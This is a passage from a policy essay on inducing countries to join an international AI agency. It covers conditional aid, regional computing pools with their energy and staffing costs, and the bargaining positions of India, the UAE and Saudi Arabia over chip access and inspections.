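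Founders could link the fund to an agency but make only some of its aid conditional. The UN suggests releasing some grants only as countries reach agreed milestones, and one milestone could be setting up an office that reports AI incidents. Founders could leave basic training and internet access open to everyone and reserve extra computing power for members. Cutting off all aid to a poor country whose government will not sign would mainly hurt people who had no part in the decision.

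The founders should also give outsiders some help out of self-interest. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit even with China, because collisions endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks would similarly protect members, because an attacker can use an unprotected country's computers to reach them.

Chips are of little use without electricity, internet connections and people who can run them. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 520 chips in the earlier example would need 0.7 megawatts around the clock. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs almost $1 million a year, which must still be paid after the grant ends. The UN says the least prepared countries have unreliable internet and unstable energy. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Trained staff may also leave for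 better-paid jobs abroad. In 2022, only about one in five AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

Regional pools handle these problems better than giving each country its own chips. Organizers could put the chips where power is reliable, hire one skilled team, and let people in neighbouring countries use them over the internet. They could also close a country's account if it left the agency. This makes a pool the most promising inducement on offer for the poorest states, although the Bridgetown proposal does not make access depend on membership of any organization. The host government could threaten to seize the chips or cut off its neighbours, so joint ownership and a second site would be sensible. Countries with poor internet would first need help improving their connections.

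### India and the Gulf states

India and the richer Gulf states have no frontier AI developer, but they can afford their own data centers. They could become important members of an agency or leave serious gaps in its coverage by staying out. A share of a $3 billion fund would not influence their decision much.

India has been more willing to lead discussions than to accept limits. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, called there for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), begins with the principle that humanity should share AI's benefits.

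Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms for developing countries. In 2025 India was the largest market open to foreign technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, so companies would be reluctant to lose it. But India might use that bargaining power only for itself. Its 2008 nuclear exemption did not help other countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An offer to India would probably need to include a reliable supply of chips, a lasting seat on the agency's board, and limits high enough not to restrict its current plans. India accepted a similar seat at the IAEA in 1957 while avoiding most inspections. The AI agency's founders should give India the seat only if it accepts the same inspections as every other member. The founders would have to accept inspections too, because India has objected for decades to nuclear rules that bind some states more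 than others.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best candidates for Belfield's kind of condition because they have money and energy but depend on foreign chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That November the US Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

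Both companies accepted conditions to get chips, so this inducement works on buyers of their size. But the United States set those conditions, largely to keep the technology from reaching China. To use the same inducement, an agency would need the United States to add international safety standards to its export licences. Until that happens, the Gulf states can get the chips they most want directly from Washington, and an agency has little else to offer them.
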